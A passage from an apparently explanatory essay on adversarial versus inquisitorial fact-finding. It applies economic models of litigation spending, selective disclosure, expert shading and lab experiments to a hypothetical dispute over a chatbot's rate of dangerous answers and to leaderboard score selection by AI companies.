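As the model predicted, players spent more under the adversarial version, but under both versions they spent more than it predicted. Two adversarial players together spent about 106 units on a dispute over 100 units when they had no chance to settle, and about 149 after settlement talks failed. People in other contest experiments have also tended to overspend, so the equilibrium figures may understate what real rivals would spend.

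Settlement made up for some of this. Adversarial players settled more often, probably because they had more to save by avoiding a trial. But averaged over all the disputes that could have settled, trial costs were still higher in the adversarial version, at about 73 units per dispute compared with 58 in the inquisitorial version.

There is weaker evidence that procedure affects how careful people are. More doctors took care under the inquisitorial version, but the difference was statistically significant only when players could not settle, and it lost significance once the analysis accounted for the cost of care. Careful doctors did win more often under the inquisitorial version.

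That last result depends heavily on the experiment's design, in which the simulated judge always favoured the side that was in the right and the investigation cost nothing. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about whether a judge's findings would be correct than about how people spend when those findings carry more weight.

### Whether the cancelled spending is wasted

Spending that leaves the odds unchanged can still help the regulator. The contest function leaves this out because it treats F as fixed, so the chance of a correct ruling is the same whether each side spends 1 or 25. It also treats spending on more tests the same as spending on a more polished witness.

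Suppose instead that both experts test the chatbot honestly and report everything, and the regulator pools their results. If they ask it 100 questions between them, the combined rate of dangerous answers will be above the 8% limit about 68% of the time. If they ask 1,000, it will be above the limit about 98% of the time. Even if the experts' efforts to influence the regulator cancel out, the extra 900 questions reduce the chance of a wrong ruling by about 30 percentage points. If those questions cost $300,000, they are worth buying whenever a wrong ruling would cost society more than $1 million.

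The New Jersey win rates cannot rule out a benefit of this kind. If employers deserve to win 45 of 100 disputes, arbitrators might reject 20 good employer offers and accept 20 bad ones when neither side has a lawyer. With lawyers on both sides, the arbitrators might make only five mistakes in each direction. Employers would win 45 cases either way, but the number of wrong decisions would fall from 40 to 10. A researcher could detect the improvement only by knowing which offers deserved to win.

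Ashenfelter and colleagues accept that having lawyers on both sides may make the results less variable even if the average award stays the same, but they leave open whether that would be worth the cost. They also found one sign that lawyers were useful early on. Between 1978 and 1983, having a lawyer for the employer narrowed the gap between the two offers by more than half a percentage point, perhaps because the lawyers talked their clients out of unrealistic positions. The effect disappeared after 1983, while the use of lawyers kept rising.

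Parisi also argues that efforts that cancel out for the parties can benefit society, since each side may expose flaws in the other's evidence. *Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) shows that a contest function can describe a dispute in which the money buys real evidence. In its model, each side pays to gather evidence, and a court uses it to update its belief about whether the defendant is guilty. Under certain assumptions about how the court weighs the evidence, each side's chance of winning follows a formula like the one above.

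Their court, however, takes the evidence at face value, regardless of how each side obtained it. A regulator that did the same would give the developer's figure of 5% equal weight whether it came from the expert's only test or from the most favorable of ten.

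## What happens when each side chooses which test results to report

Selective reporting means running several tests and disclosing only the favourable ones. Every figure in such a report can be true. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when a decision-maker can learn the truth from parties who can withhold information but cannot lie. A decision-maker who knows what a party could have found, and what that party wants, may be able to infer what it is hiding without hearing from anyone else. A less sophisticated decision-maker can also do well if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each then has a reason to reveal what the other conceals.

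### What silence gives away

Suppose the regulator thinks the rate of dangerous answers is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 20%, and knows that the developer has measured it exactly. The developer can publish the result or say nothing. If the regulator took silence to mean 10%, the average, a developer with any lower figure would publish. The regulator would then infer from silence that the rate was between 10% and 20%, or 15% on average, so a developer with 12% would publish too. The same reasoning repeats until only a developer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling, and it can happen with only one self-interested party, as long as the listener is sceptical.

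Unravelling stops early if the developer might really have no result. If there is a 75% chance that it has run the test, it publishes only results below 13.3%. When it publishes nothing, two explanations are equally likely. It may have no result, in which case the regulator's best guess is 10%, or it may be hiding one between 13.3% and 20%, which would average 16.7%. The regulator therefore estimates 13.3%, and a developer with exactly that result does equally well by publishing or hiding it. The regulator learns the true rate half the time.

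A naive regulator would treat silence as uninformative and keep its estimate at 10%. The developer would then publish only results below 10%, and the regulator's estimates would average 8.1% across all possible chatbots, although the true average is 10%. If a critic also has a 75% chance of holding the result and publishes it when it is above 10%, the average estimate returns to 10%, and the regulator learns the true rate 75% of the time. Gentzkow and Kamenica, drawing on Milgrom and Roberts, state more generally that all the information is disclosed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

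When the regulator is sceptical, adding a critic also has a drawback. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that two opposed parties who may hold the same evidence each disclose less than they would alone. In the example, silence from both sides no longer counts against the developer, because the critic could be hiding a low figure. The regulator's estimate after joint silence is 10%, so the developer stops publishing results between 10% and 13.3%. The critic will publish those results if it has them, but if it doesn't, the regulator loses a figure that the developer would have published if there were no critic. This regulator still gains overall from having the critic, but Kartik and colleagues point out that other decision-makers, who care more about the missing results, would do better with one party.

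A party can also question its opponent to persuade the court that the opponent withheld something relevant. In Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, this makes the court's decisions worse without appropriate safeguards.

### A regulator that believes what it hears

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, studied a jury that starts out biased and treats the evidence as a random sample, even though each side reports selectively. The jury still reaches the decision that full information would support if both sides choose to produce evidence. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, describes the setup as a series of coin tosses in which one side reports only the heads and the other only the tails.

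Suppose the critic reports only dangerous answers from the chatbot and the developer reports only safe ones. If they report H and T answers respectively, the naive regulator estimates the rate of dangerous answers as H/(H + T). Each question costs c = $100 to ask and grade. Each percentage point of the regulator's estimate is worth $10,000 to either side, so moving the estimate from 0% to 100% would be worth V = $1 million.

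If the true rate is θ, the critic needs 1/θ questions on average to get a dangerous answer, and the developer needs 1/(1 − θ) to get a safe one. Leaving luck aside, each side keeps asking until one more useful answer costs as much as it gains:

critic: V·T/(H + T)² = c/θ

developer: V·H/(H + T)² = c/(1 − θ)

Dividing the second line by the first gives H/T = θ/(1 − θ), so the regulator's estimate is exactly θ. When θ is 10%, each side asks 900 questions and spends $90,000. The critic reports 90 dangerous answers and leaves out 810 safe ones, while the developer reports 810 safe answers and leaves out 90 dangerous ones. The regulator therefore sees 900 reported answers, of which 90 are dangerous. The selection cancels out because dangerous answers take, on average, nine times as many questions to find as safe ones, and that ratio is what the regulator wants to know.

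The regulator's initial bias can also cancel out. Suppose the regulator begins as if it had already seen 50 dangerous answers and 50 safe ones. The critic now produces only 40 dangerous answers and the developer 760 safe ones, so the totals are still 90 and 810. But if the regulator began with more than 90 imaginary dangerous answers, the critic would have no reason to ask questions, and the estimate could be wrong.

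As Botelho explains, Farmer and Pecorino challenged this result in 2000 with a different kind of bias, one that multiplies the evidence. If the regulator counted every dangerous answer twice, the two sides would still ask the same number of questions, but the estimate would be 18%. More evidence from both sides would not correct it. The original result also holds only if the two sides have equal stakes and pay the same price per question.

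In Botelho's own model, the court can appoint an expert, rely on both parties, or believe only one of them, rather than following a fixed rule. Parties who expect the court to discount one-sided evidence may gain by reporting something unfavourable to themselves. Plaintiffs, for instance, often prefer to give a modest estimate of their losses that the court will probably accept, rather than a large one it may not believe. In the model, the parties' expectations of the court and the court's initial beliefs affect what the parties report and can affect the result.

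### The best of ten tests

An expert often reports only a single figure, so the regulator has no answers to count. In their later comparison of the two procedures, Kobayashi and Froeb model the adversarial one as an estimate based on each side's most favourable piece of evidence, and the inquisitorial one as the average of a neutral sample.

Suppose an expert can test the chatbot in many ways, each with its own questions and grading rules. The results are normally distributed around the true rate of 10%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so about two-thirds of designs give a figure between 8% and 12%. Each side tries ten designs, and the developer reports its lowest result while the critic reports its highest. The lowest of ten such results is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the developer reports about 6.9%. The critic reports about 13.1%, and the midpoint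 is 10%.

If only the developer reports, a naive regulator believes its figure of 6.9%. Under a rule that withdraws any chatbot with a rate above 8%, the developer has an 82% chance of finding at least one test design that keeps this chatbot on sale. If both sides report, the midpoint of their figures would fall below 8% only about 1% of the time.

The right correction to the developer's figure depends on how many designs the developer tried, which the developer may not reveal. A regulator that knew the developer had tried ten could add 3.1 points. The best of three designs would average 8.3%, and the best of 100 would average 5.0%, the figure that the developer's expert gave in the original dispute.

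The midpoint removes the bias, but it can waste information from the 20 tests. The table compares its variance with that of a neutral expert's average for two patterns of scatter.

| How single results scatter | Midpoint of two best-of-ten reports | Average of 20 neutral tests |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.0034 | 0.0042 |
| Normally, with a variance of 1 | 0.172 | 0.050 |

When test results are spread evenly between two fixed limits, the midpoint is slightly more accurate. Each side's best result out of ten usually falls close to one of the limits, so the regulator can tell roughly where both limits are and therefore where the centre is. The midpoint has this advantage only when each side runs at least eight tests.

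A normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, so the most extreme of ten results depends heavily on luck. For the chatbot, the midpoint has a standard deviation of 0.83 percentage points, compared with 0.45 for the neutral average. The 20 partisan tests therefore give about as precise an estimate as six neutral ones. Running more tests improves the midpoint only slowly. With 100 tests on each side, its standard deviation is still 0.61, compared with 0.14 for the neutral average.

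The midpoint is also biased when the scatter is lopsided. Suppose results from reasonable designs follow an exponential distribution that starts at 8% and averages 10%, so most are just above 8% and a few very harsh designs give much higher results. The lowest of the developer's ten results is then about 8.2%, and the highest of the critic's ten is about 13.9%. Their midpoint is about 11%, above the 10% average, because the critic has more room to find an extreme result. A regulator would need to know the shape of the scatter to correct for this, but can learn very little about it from seeing two results out of 20.

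These comparisons assume that the neutral expert runs as many tests as the two partisans together. Posner thought that a neutral investigator would tend to stop early. An investigator who stopped after five tests would do slightly worse than the partisans even with normal scatter.

### Choosing the best of many on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the answer they prefer. The votes determine each model's rank on a leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. A company that does this can see all 27 scores and publish only the best.

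If the 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only through noise in the voting, the highest score would be about two standard deviations above the average. In practice some variants are better than others, and a company can legitimately look for the best one and release it. But part of the winner's score comes from luck, and users won't benefit from that part. If the company releases a different variant, users also won't benefit from any real advantage the winner had.

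The public also has no opposing report to compare with the company's. Rival companies publish their own best scores, so all the published scores are biased upwards. These biases cancel out in a comparison between companies only if each company has tried about the same number of variants.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI companies. Each company gets a new, noisy benchmark score every round and publishes its highest score so far. After 40 rounds, a company whose model never improved would, on average, have a published score about 2.2 standard deviations of noise above the model's real level.

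The simulation also compares public benchmarks with benchmarks whose questions and weighting are secret. Secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Secrecy plausibly helps only in part because a company that can't easily train its model on unseen questions can still test it several times and publish the best score.

### Why an expert may search less when another is present

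In most of the examples so far, a second partisan has made the regulator better informed. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) identifies an effect in the other direction. When evidence takes resources to find and is easy to hide, each expert searches less if other experts are present, even experts on the opposite side.

Suppose the regulator starts out 65% confident that the chatbot's rate is under the 8% limit. For $12,000, the developer's expert can run a search that has an even chance of finding favourable evidence. Reporting that evidence would raise the regulator's confidence to 80%. If the expert reports nothing, the regulator's confidence falls to 50%, because it expects the expert to have searched. Each percentage point is worth $1,000 to the developer. Half the time, the search leaves the regulator at 80% instead of 50%, so it is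 worth $15,000 on average and the developer pays for it.

Now suppose the critic has commissioned a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. The critic will keep a favourable result to itself, but the regulator knows about the test and can treat the critic's silence as good news for the chatbot. Consider what happens if the developer skips its search when there was favourable evidence to find:

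1. The regulator hears nothing from the developer, and its belief drops to 50%.
2. In these cases the chatbot has an 80% chance of being under the limit, so the critic's test comes out in its favour 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).
3. A favourable result takes the regulator from 50% to 80%, and an unfavourable one takes it to 20%. The average is 60.8%.

The critic's test therefore offsets about a third of the drop in the regulator's average belief caused by the developer's silence. If the developer had found and published its evidence, that belief would have averaged 80% with or without the critic. The gain from publishing is now 19.2 points instead of 30, which makes the search worth $9,600. The search costs more than that, so the developer doesn't commission it.

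Kartik and colleagues derive this from a general result about disagreement, set out in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (2019). If two people disagree about how likely something is but agree on how to interpret new evidence, each expects the evidence to bring the other closer to their own view on average. They expect better evidence to bring the other person closer still. An expert with good news that the regulator hasn't heard therefore expects any other informative source to move the regulator partway toward the expert's view.

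In this example the regulator still gains from the critic's arrival, because it learns more from the critic's test than it would have from the lost search. But Kartik and colleagues show that in other cases a decision-maker prefers one well-informed partisan to several who have each done less work.

Dewatripont and Tirole's decision-maker could avoid this problem by raising the reward until both evaluators searched. Here the developer's stake is fixed at $1,000 a point, so the regulator can't raise it to make the developer search.

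The argument also assumes that each equal increase in the regulator's confidence is worth the same to the developer. That is doubtful when the regulator will keep the chatbot on sale only above some level of confidence. A search that could raise confidence past that level might remain worthwhile with a critic present, or become more worthwhile.

One remedy is to make experts publish everything they find, but this can discourage them from looking. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, point out that a party that only wants to influence the decision-maker has no reason to collect evidence if it must reveal all of it. In the example, if the regulator would also believe 50% after seeing the other results, the search has an even chance of leading to 80% or 50%. The average is 65%, where the regulator started, so the developer would pay $12,000 for no expected gain. Xu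 and Suen find that allowing more concealment can lead to more disclosure, because it encourages the search.

### Costs of publishing and costs of hiding

Kartik and colleagues (2026) take the evidence as given and study when experts will disclose it. If neither disclosure nor concealment has a cost, and the experts' evidence is independent given the truth, an expert discloses the same results whether or not anyone else is reporting. Adding another expert can then only help the decision-maker. The outcome changes when either disclosure or concealment has a cost.

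Publishing can be expensive, because lawyers may have to review the documents and the results may reveal trade secrets to competitors. Suppose the developer already has the favourable evidence from the last example, and publishing it would cost $25,000. Without the critic, publishing gains 30 points, worth $30,000, so the developer publishes. With the critic's test, publishing gains only 19.2 points, worth $19,200, so the developer withholds the evidence and relies on the critic's test for part of the benefit.

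Hiding evidence can also lead to fines. In January 2015, American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Suppose the developer has evidence that puts the chance of being under the limit at only 40%, while the regulator would assume 50% if the developer reported nothing. Hiding the evidence keeps the regulator's estimate 10 points higher, which is worth $10,000 to the developer. If the expected penalty for hiding it is $8,000, the developer hides it. But when the critic's test is still to come, the regulator's estimate after the developer's silence will average only 46.4% in such cases. Hiding is then worth $6,400, less than the expected penalty, so the developer publishes.

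In both cases the critic's test moves the regulator's belief, on average, towards what the developer already knows. This helps a developer that has withheld good evidence and hurts one that has withheld bad evidence. So when publishing is costly, each expert discloses less as the others disclose more. When hiding is costly, each discloses more as the others do, so adding an expert gives the decision-maker both new evidence and more disclosure from the other experts.

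Kartik and colleagues give a numerical example in which adding an opposing expert leaves the decision-maker worse off. The two possible answers are initially equally likely, and each expert has a result 80% of the time. Of these results, 30% are conclusive, and the rest favour the correct answer 70% of the time. An expert publishes a result only if it moves the decision-maker's belief by more than 36 percentage points in the expert's favour. An expert working alone publishes all favourable results, both conclusive and suggestive, because even a suggestive one raises the belief to 70%, from 31% when nothing is published. The decision-maker's average squared error is then 0.1864, compared with 0.25 with no evidence.

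When an opponent is also reporting, an expert who withholds a suggestive result can expect a belief of about 34%. Publishing the result would then gain the expert slightly less than 36 points, which no longer covers the cost of publishing. Both experts therefore publish only conclusive results, and the average squared error rises to 0.19.

The loss is only about 2%, and it depends on the exact cost of publishing. If that cost rises slightly, to 38 points, there is an equilibrium in which one expert stops reporting, the other goes back to publishing suggestive results, and the error returns to 0.1864. A regulator that slightly reduced the cost of publishing could therefore end up with worse information, though the example gives no reason to think this is common.

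The same reasoning applies to the regulator's own tests, which saved money in Parisi's model. If publishing is costly, a small free test by the regulator can lead a party to withhold evidence more informative than the test.

### Hidden facts in the laboratory

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in an experiment published in 2000. Each dispute had a party that deserved to win, "Mr. Right", and one that deserved to lose, "Mr. Wrong", who knew a fact that discredited his own case. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the questioning, and a referee listened passively and then decided. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the questioning, and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result.

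When only Mr. Wrong knew anything about the hidden fact, the inquisitorial version revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When Mr. Right had a clue about it, the adversarial version did better on both measures. An opponent seems useful mainly when it has some idea what to look for. A critic who had heard that the chatbot gave bad advice about children's doses could press the developer for those results, but might never ask for them without that lead.

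Some of the disputes ended with the fact still hidden. Shin had predicted that when one party was better informed, adversarial decision-makers would be more accurate in such cases, because they could draw the right conclusion from that party's failure to prove its case. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, found that the participants did not reason this way. In the later version of the study, *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (2004), inquisitorial decisions were more accurate when the fact stayed hidden.

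The adversarial decision-makers were also more likely to divide the money equally. Splitting the difference works well when both sides have selected their evidence to the same degree, as with the two best-of-ten reports. In these disputes only one side had a damaging fact to hide, and an equal split gave that side half the money when it deserved to lose.

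## How far each side departs from the best reading of shared evidence

Two experts who publish every result can still disagree about what the results mean. Suppose the developer's expert and the critic's expert both have the same 400 answers, of which 40, or 10%, are dangerous on the best reading. The developer's expert can argue that the test had too many questions about rare emergencies, so the rate in ordinary use is lower. The critic's expert can argue that real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than the test did, so the rate is higher. Each may be shading, which means interpreting the evidence more favourably to their own side than the best reading supports.

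Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial decision-making*, work out how far each side will depart from the best reading of the evidence. They assume that everyone knows the evidence but the court can't interpret it without help. Each side offers a statistical model of how the evidence arose, and the court adopts the one that seems more likely. In one of their examples, a merger trial, opposing economists build rival models to predict prices after the merger, and the tribunal has to choose between them even though it could not have built either.

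The best reading of the shared evidence is the one with the highest likelihood, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the reading were true. A party that moves its claim away from the best reading wins less often but gains more when it wins.

### A perfect judge and a coin-tossing judge

The court compares likelihoods with some error. If one reading is R times as likely as the other, the court picks it with odds of R^λ to 1, where λ measures the court's discernment. This is the same contest function as before, with likelihood in place of money. If one reading is twice as likely as the other, the court picks it 54% of the time when λ is 0.25, 67% when λ is 1, and 94% when λ is 4.

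A perfect judge always picks the likelier reading, however small the difference. If the critic claimed 12% before such a judge, the developer could claim 8.1%, which is slightly closer to the best reading of 10%, and be sure to win. The critic would then do better with 11.8%, and so on until both claimed 10%. The judge would reach the best reading, as a neutral expert would, even though the judge couldn't work it out. Froeb and colleagues compare this to final-offer arbitration, the system used in New Jersey, where an extreme offer also risks losing to a more reasonable one.

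When λ is 0, the judge tosses a coin. An extreme claim is then as likely to win as a moderate one, so the developer claims 0% and the critic claims 100%.

Each side wins half its cases when the judge decides by coin toss, and its win rate also approaches half as the judge becomes perfect. So we can infer very little about how good a court is from an even record of wins and losses.

### A worked case

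Real judges are somewhere in between. Froeb and colleagues let each side choose both its central claim and how much scatter its model allows. A simplified version fixes the scatter and assumes that likelihood follows a normal curve, falling off equally in both directions.

Let the evidence consist of n observations with average m and spread s, where s is the standard deviation of a single observation. The critic claims m + c, the developer claims m − d, and p is the critic's chance of winning. Then

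p/(1 − p) = exp(−λn(c² − d²)/2s²)

and the average decision is m + pc − (1 − p)d. If the critic raises its claim by a small amount, it gains that amount in the share p of cases that it wins. But its chance of winning falls at the rate p(1 − p)λnc/s², and each lost win costs it the whole gap between the claims, c + d. The gain and the loss balance when

(1 − p)·λ·n·c·(c + d)/s² = 1

The developer faces the same problem in reverse, so c = d and p = 1/2. The condition becomes λnc²/s² = 1, and each side shades by

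c = d = s/√(λn)

For yes-or-no observations with a 10% rate, s is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, or 30 percentage points. With 400 answers and λ = 1, each side shades its estimate by 30/√400 = 1.5 points, so the developer claims 8.5% and the critic claims 11.5%.

Suppose the developer has claimed 8.5%. A critic that honestly claimed 10% would win 62% of the time, and the decision would average 9.4%. If the critic claimed 13%, it would win 18% of the time, and the average would be 9.3%. If it claimed 11.5%, it would win half the time, and the decision would average 10%, the highest average any claim could produce.

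More data and a more discerning judge both bring the claims together.

| Answers tested | Discernment (λ) | Developer claims | Critic claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 8.5% | 11.5% |
| 1,600 | 1 | 9.25% | 10.75% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| 400 | 1/4 | 7% | 13% |
| 400 | 1/9 | 5.5% | 14.5% |

Because λ and n enter the formula only as a product, a judge with a quarter of the discernment needs four times as much data to restrain the parties equally. In the original dispute, the experts reported 5% and 16%. If both had read the same 400 answers, that gap would imply a λ of only about 0.07.

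It is hard to say what λ would be in practice. Froeb and colleagues cite the statistician I. J. Good, who thought the smallest change in odds that people can perceive in everyday use was from even to about 5 to 4. If the best reading of 400 answers is 10%, that reading is only 5/4 times as likely as 9% or 11%. So a regulator judging by intuition could hardly detect shading of one percentage point.

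When λ is 1, each side shades its claim by exactly one standard error, the usual measure of how far a sample average may be from the truth. The two sides therefore claim 8.5% and 11.5%, and 400 answers can't rule out either figure. But the regulator isn't told that 10% fits the evidence best. If it picks one of the two claims, the choice adds as much variance as the sample already had, so its decision is as noisy as a neutral reading of 200 answers. It can avoid this by ruling for an average of the two claims, weighted by how likely each seems. In the model, this leaves the parties' incentives unchanged, so they make the same claims.

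The parties may not pay for much more data. In the symmetric case, the decision averages 10% however many answers they test, so a party that cares only about the average gains nothing from a larger sample. A party that dislikes risk does gain, because the decision varies less.

The model also assumes that every percentage point matters to both sides. If the regulator picks one claim and withdraws any chatbot with a rate above 8%, the side that the evidence supports has no reason to shade its claim. The critic can claim 10%, the best reading, because that is already above the threshold. The developer has to claim 8% to avoid withdrawal, and with λ = 1 it would win 29% of the time on 400 answers and about 3% on 1,600.

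A judge who can't follow either expert may also ignore both, which the model doesn't allow for. Peruzzi (2024) argues from American case law that economic models often have little influence on judges in competition cases, and that the adversarial process frequently neutralises these models.

### Why the more extreme side gains

Under the normal curve, claims of 5% and 15% are equally far-fetched when the best reading is 10%. This is slightly wrong for real counts. Suppose the experts have only 40 answers, four of them dangerous. That result is somewhat likelier with a true rate of 15% than with one of 5%. The developer also can't claim a rate below zero, while the critic has much more room above 10%.

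The critic therefore loses less credibility for each point of shading, so it shades further. With the exact formula for counts and λ = 1, the developer claims about 6.4% and the critic about 16.2%. The critic wins only 43% of the time, but its wins move the decision far enough to bring the average to 10.7%. The average decision is biased towards the side with the more extreme and less likely claim.

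Froeb and colleagues prove this in general and illustrate it with a dispute over damages measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence is two observations, 0.2 and 0.5, and the best reading is 0.349. The defendant claims 0.253 and the plaintiff claims 0.507. The plaintiff wins 43% of the time, so the average award is 0.362, slightly above the best reading.

The plaintiff in this example also proposes a model with about twice the variance of the defendant's. If observations vary a great deal, two low ones are weak evidence against a high average. Froeb and colleagues call this an obfuscation strategy, in which a party facing unfavorable evidence claims that it isn't very informative. The defendant instead proposes a model in which the same two observations are very informative.

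The bias in the average of the two sides' claims is small compared with the gap between them, and it shrinks faster as evidence accumulates. In the chatbot case, going from 40 answers to 400 narrows the gap from about 10 points to 3, but cuts the bias from 0.7 points to about 0.07. With a reasonable amount of data, picking one side's claim is a bigger risk for a regulator than the bias in the average. Averaging doesn't remove sampling error, since even a perfect judge could only reach the best reading of the sample the parties had.

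### When distortion costs money

In this model, the only drawback of shading is a lower chance of winning. Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, instead assume that the parties can distort the evidence itself, at a cost that rises faster the more they distort it. For example, experts might charge more for a less defensible report. Both parties know the true value, but the decision-maker does not.

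Suppose each percentage point of the regulator's estimate is worth $10,000 to either side, and a report that is d points from the truth costs $5,000 × d² on top of the fixed cost of preparing it. If only the developer reports, it understates the rate by one point, because distorting it further would cost more than it gains. If the true rate is 10%, the developer reports 9%, and the regulator, which knows how developers behave, adds the point back and estimates 10%.

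The developer distorts its report as much as it would if the regulator believed every word, even though the regulator corrects for the distortion. If the developer honestly reported 10%, the regulator would still add a percentage point and decide on 11%, so the developer has to spend $5,000 on distortion to avoid being worse off.

When both sides report, the developer says 9.5% and the critic 10.5%, and the regulator takes the average. If the reports were not exactly one point apart, the regulator would know that someone had departed from the usual pattern but not who, so it would still average them. An extra point of distortion therefore moves the decision by only half a point, and each side distorts half as much as it would alone. Because costs rise with the square of the distortion, the two sides together spend $2,500, half of what the developer spent alone.

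However, the parties now have to prepare two reports. In this example, Emons and Fluet's result implies that hearing both sides is cheaper as long as the fixed cost of a report is below $2,500. Above that, the regulator should hear only one side, or neither if accuracy matters too little to justify the expense. This partly answers Tullock's complaint that rival parties duplicate the cost of misleading the court, because they spend less in total on misleading even though they duplicate the preparation.

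The parties might not distort at all if they report in turn. If the critic speaks second and answers any exaggeration with one of its own, the developer gains little by exaggerating, and both can report 10%. But the half-point distortions are also an equilibrium when they take turns, and Emons and Fluet acknowledge that it is unclear why the parties would settle on the honest equilibrium.

A regulator could also get honest reports by punishing both sides heavily whenever their figures differed. Emons and Fluet leave out such penalties because perjury cases are very rare even though slanted testimony is common.

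These results assume that the regulator decides who must testify. If the parties decide for themselves, as Emons and Fluet assume elsewhere, a fixed cost of $20,000 would keep both silent whenever the true rate was within two points of what the regulator already expected.

In both models, the parties' claims depend on the truth or the evidence. *Dueling experts and imperfect verification* (Yee, 2008) instead describes experts who will say whatever their side needs. Evidence is either good (relevant to the question) or bad (of no value). An expert presents good evidence if it supports the client and bad evidence otherwise, so the experts always contradict each other, whichever side is right.

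Good evidence still reaches the judge because it always helps one of the two sides, and that side's expert will produce it. But Yee's judge sometimes mistakes good evidence for bad and bad for good. Suppose a regulator receives one good report and one bad one, and classifies each correctly 80% of the time. It gets both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. In the other 32%, the reports look equally good or equally bad, and it has to guess. It therefore picks the right side 80% of the time, the same as its accuracy on a single report.

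The abstract of *Dueling Experts, Evidence Production, and Imperfect Verification*, an earlier version of the article, adds that the verdict depends on the quality of the evidence but not on the quality of the experts. If this is right, the regulator should infer little from the disagreement between two experts, since they would disagree even if the chatbot were plainly safe or plainly dangerous.

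### How well lay people tell experts apart

All these arguments depend on how well the decision-maker can judge what the experts say. In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested this with 324 university students. The students had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a maths problem from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. They earned 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one, while a blank cost nothing.

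For each problem, the experimenters picked two students as experts and showed them the answer. One expert gained 50 cents for every student who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every student who did not. The other had the opposite incentives. Typically 11 students answered, so each expert could win or lose up to $5.50. Everyone knew the experts were opponents, but the students answering did not know which one was on their side.

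In theory the students should have ignored both experts, because they had no way of knowing whom to trust. But hearing two bare answers raised their chance of a correct choice by 14 percentage points compared with students who worked alone. This gain was borderline statistically significant, and the gain in earnings fell just short of significance. Most of the benefit came when both experts gave the right answer, which raised the chance of a correct choice by 37 points. The students seem to have assumed that experts who agreed were telling the truth. This was a good assumption, since both experts lied about the same problem only twice.

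Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that competition by itself makes experts honest enough to improve decisions. That reading is generous, because the result depends on some experts telling the truth against their own interests. Student volunteers playing for a few dollars may do this more readily than professionals who want another contract.

In another version, the experts had to give reasons and had three chances to answer each other. They could choose from a list of correct and incorrect reasons or write their own. As Yee's model predicts, the expert on the students' side always told the truth and the other always lied, so the students always faced a contradiction. Even so, the students were 43 to 44 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than students working alone. Since the experts were no more honest than before, the improvement must have come from the reasons.

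Penalties for lying worked slightly better, raising the chance of a correct answer by 50 to 56 points. A $1 fine did nearly as well as a $15 one, although lying could earn an expert far more than $1. When there was no fine but a 50% chance that the experimenters would replace a false answer with the true one, the experts were no more honest, and the students' gain was only 23 points.

The averages hide a large difference between easy and hard problems. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) separated the two and counted a problem as hard if fewer than half of the students working alone got it right. The table shows estimated earnings per problem.

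| What the students heard | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.29 | $0.02 |
| Two bare answers | $0.25 | $0.13 |
| Two answers with reasons, free to give | $0.45 | $0.12 |
| Two answers with reasons, $1 each to give | $0.41 | $0.12 |
| Two answers, $1 fine for lying | $0.44 | $0.36 |
| Two answers, $15 fine for lying | $0.53 | $0.40 |

These are regression estimates, which is why one exceeds the 50-cent maximum. If nobody left a problem blank, earning 45 cents means getting 95% of problems right, and earning 12 cents means getting 62% right. Students who heard both sides' reasons judged easy problems very well but did little better than chance on hard ones, even though one of the experts always knew and gave the right answer. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect the reasons for hard problems were too difficult to follow, or the exchange turned into accusations of lying.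 Fines helped more on hard problems because the students could rely on the experts' honesty without following the argument.

The estimates for any single condition are rough. With a 50% chance of checking, students lost an estimated 9 cents per hard problem, but when the experimenters added a $1 fine for detected lies, students earned an estimated 43 cents, more than on easy problems. The weak results for reasons on hard problems are more convincing because they are the same whether or not the experts had to pay to speak.

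The students' ability mattered less once the experts explained themselves. With bare answers, students with lower maths scores earned 7 cents per problem, less than the 9 cents that similar students earned alone, while stronger students earned 19 cents. When the experts could give reasons freely, the weaker group earned 27 cents and the stronger group 34, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even the weaker group included students with scores of up to 660 out of 800, which is higher than most test-takers score. Ordinary jurors might find the same arguments harder, though they have more than a minute to think and can discuss the evidence.

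If these results carry over to other disputes, a judge's λ falls as the question gets harder. People mostly hire experts for hard questions. A regulator's staff could easily see that an answer recommending an adult dose for a small child is dangerous, but they would find it harder to judge whether 400 test questions resemble what patients ask. If λ were 1 for the dispute over doses and 1/9 for the one over sampling, each side would shade three times as far on sampling, given the same amount of data. An expert with a weak case would also have good reason to move the argument to sampling.

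## Which experts are hired, which way they lean and who can afford more

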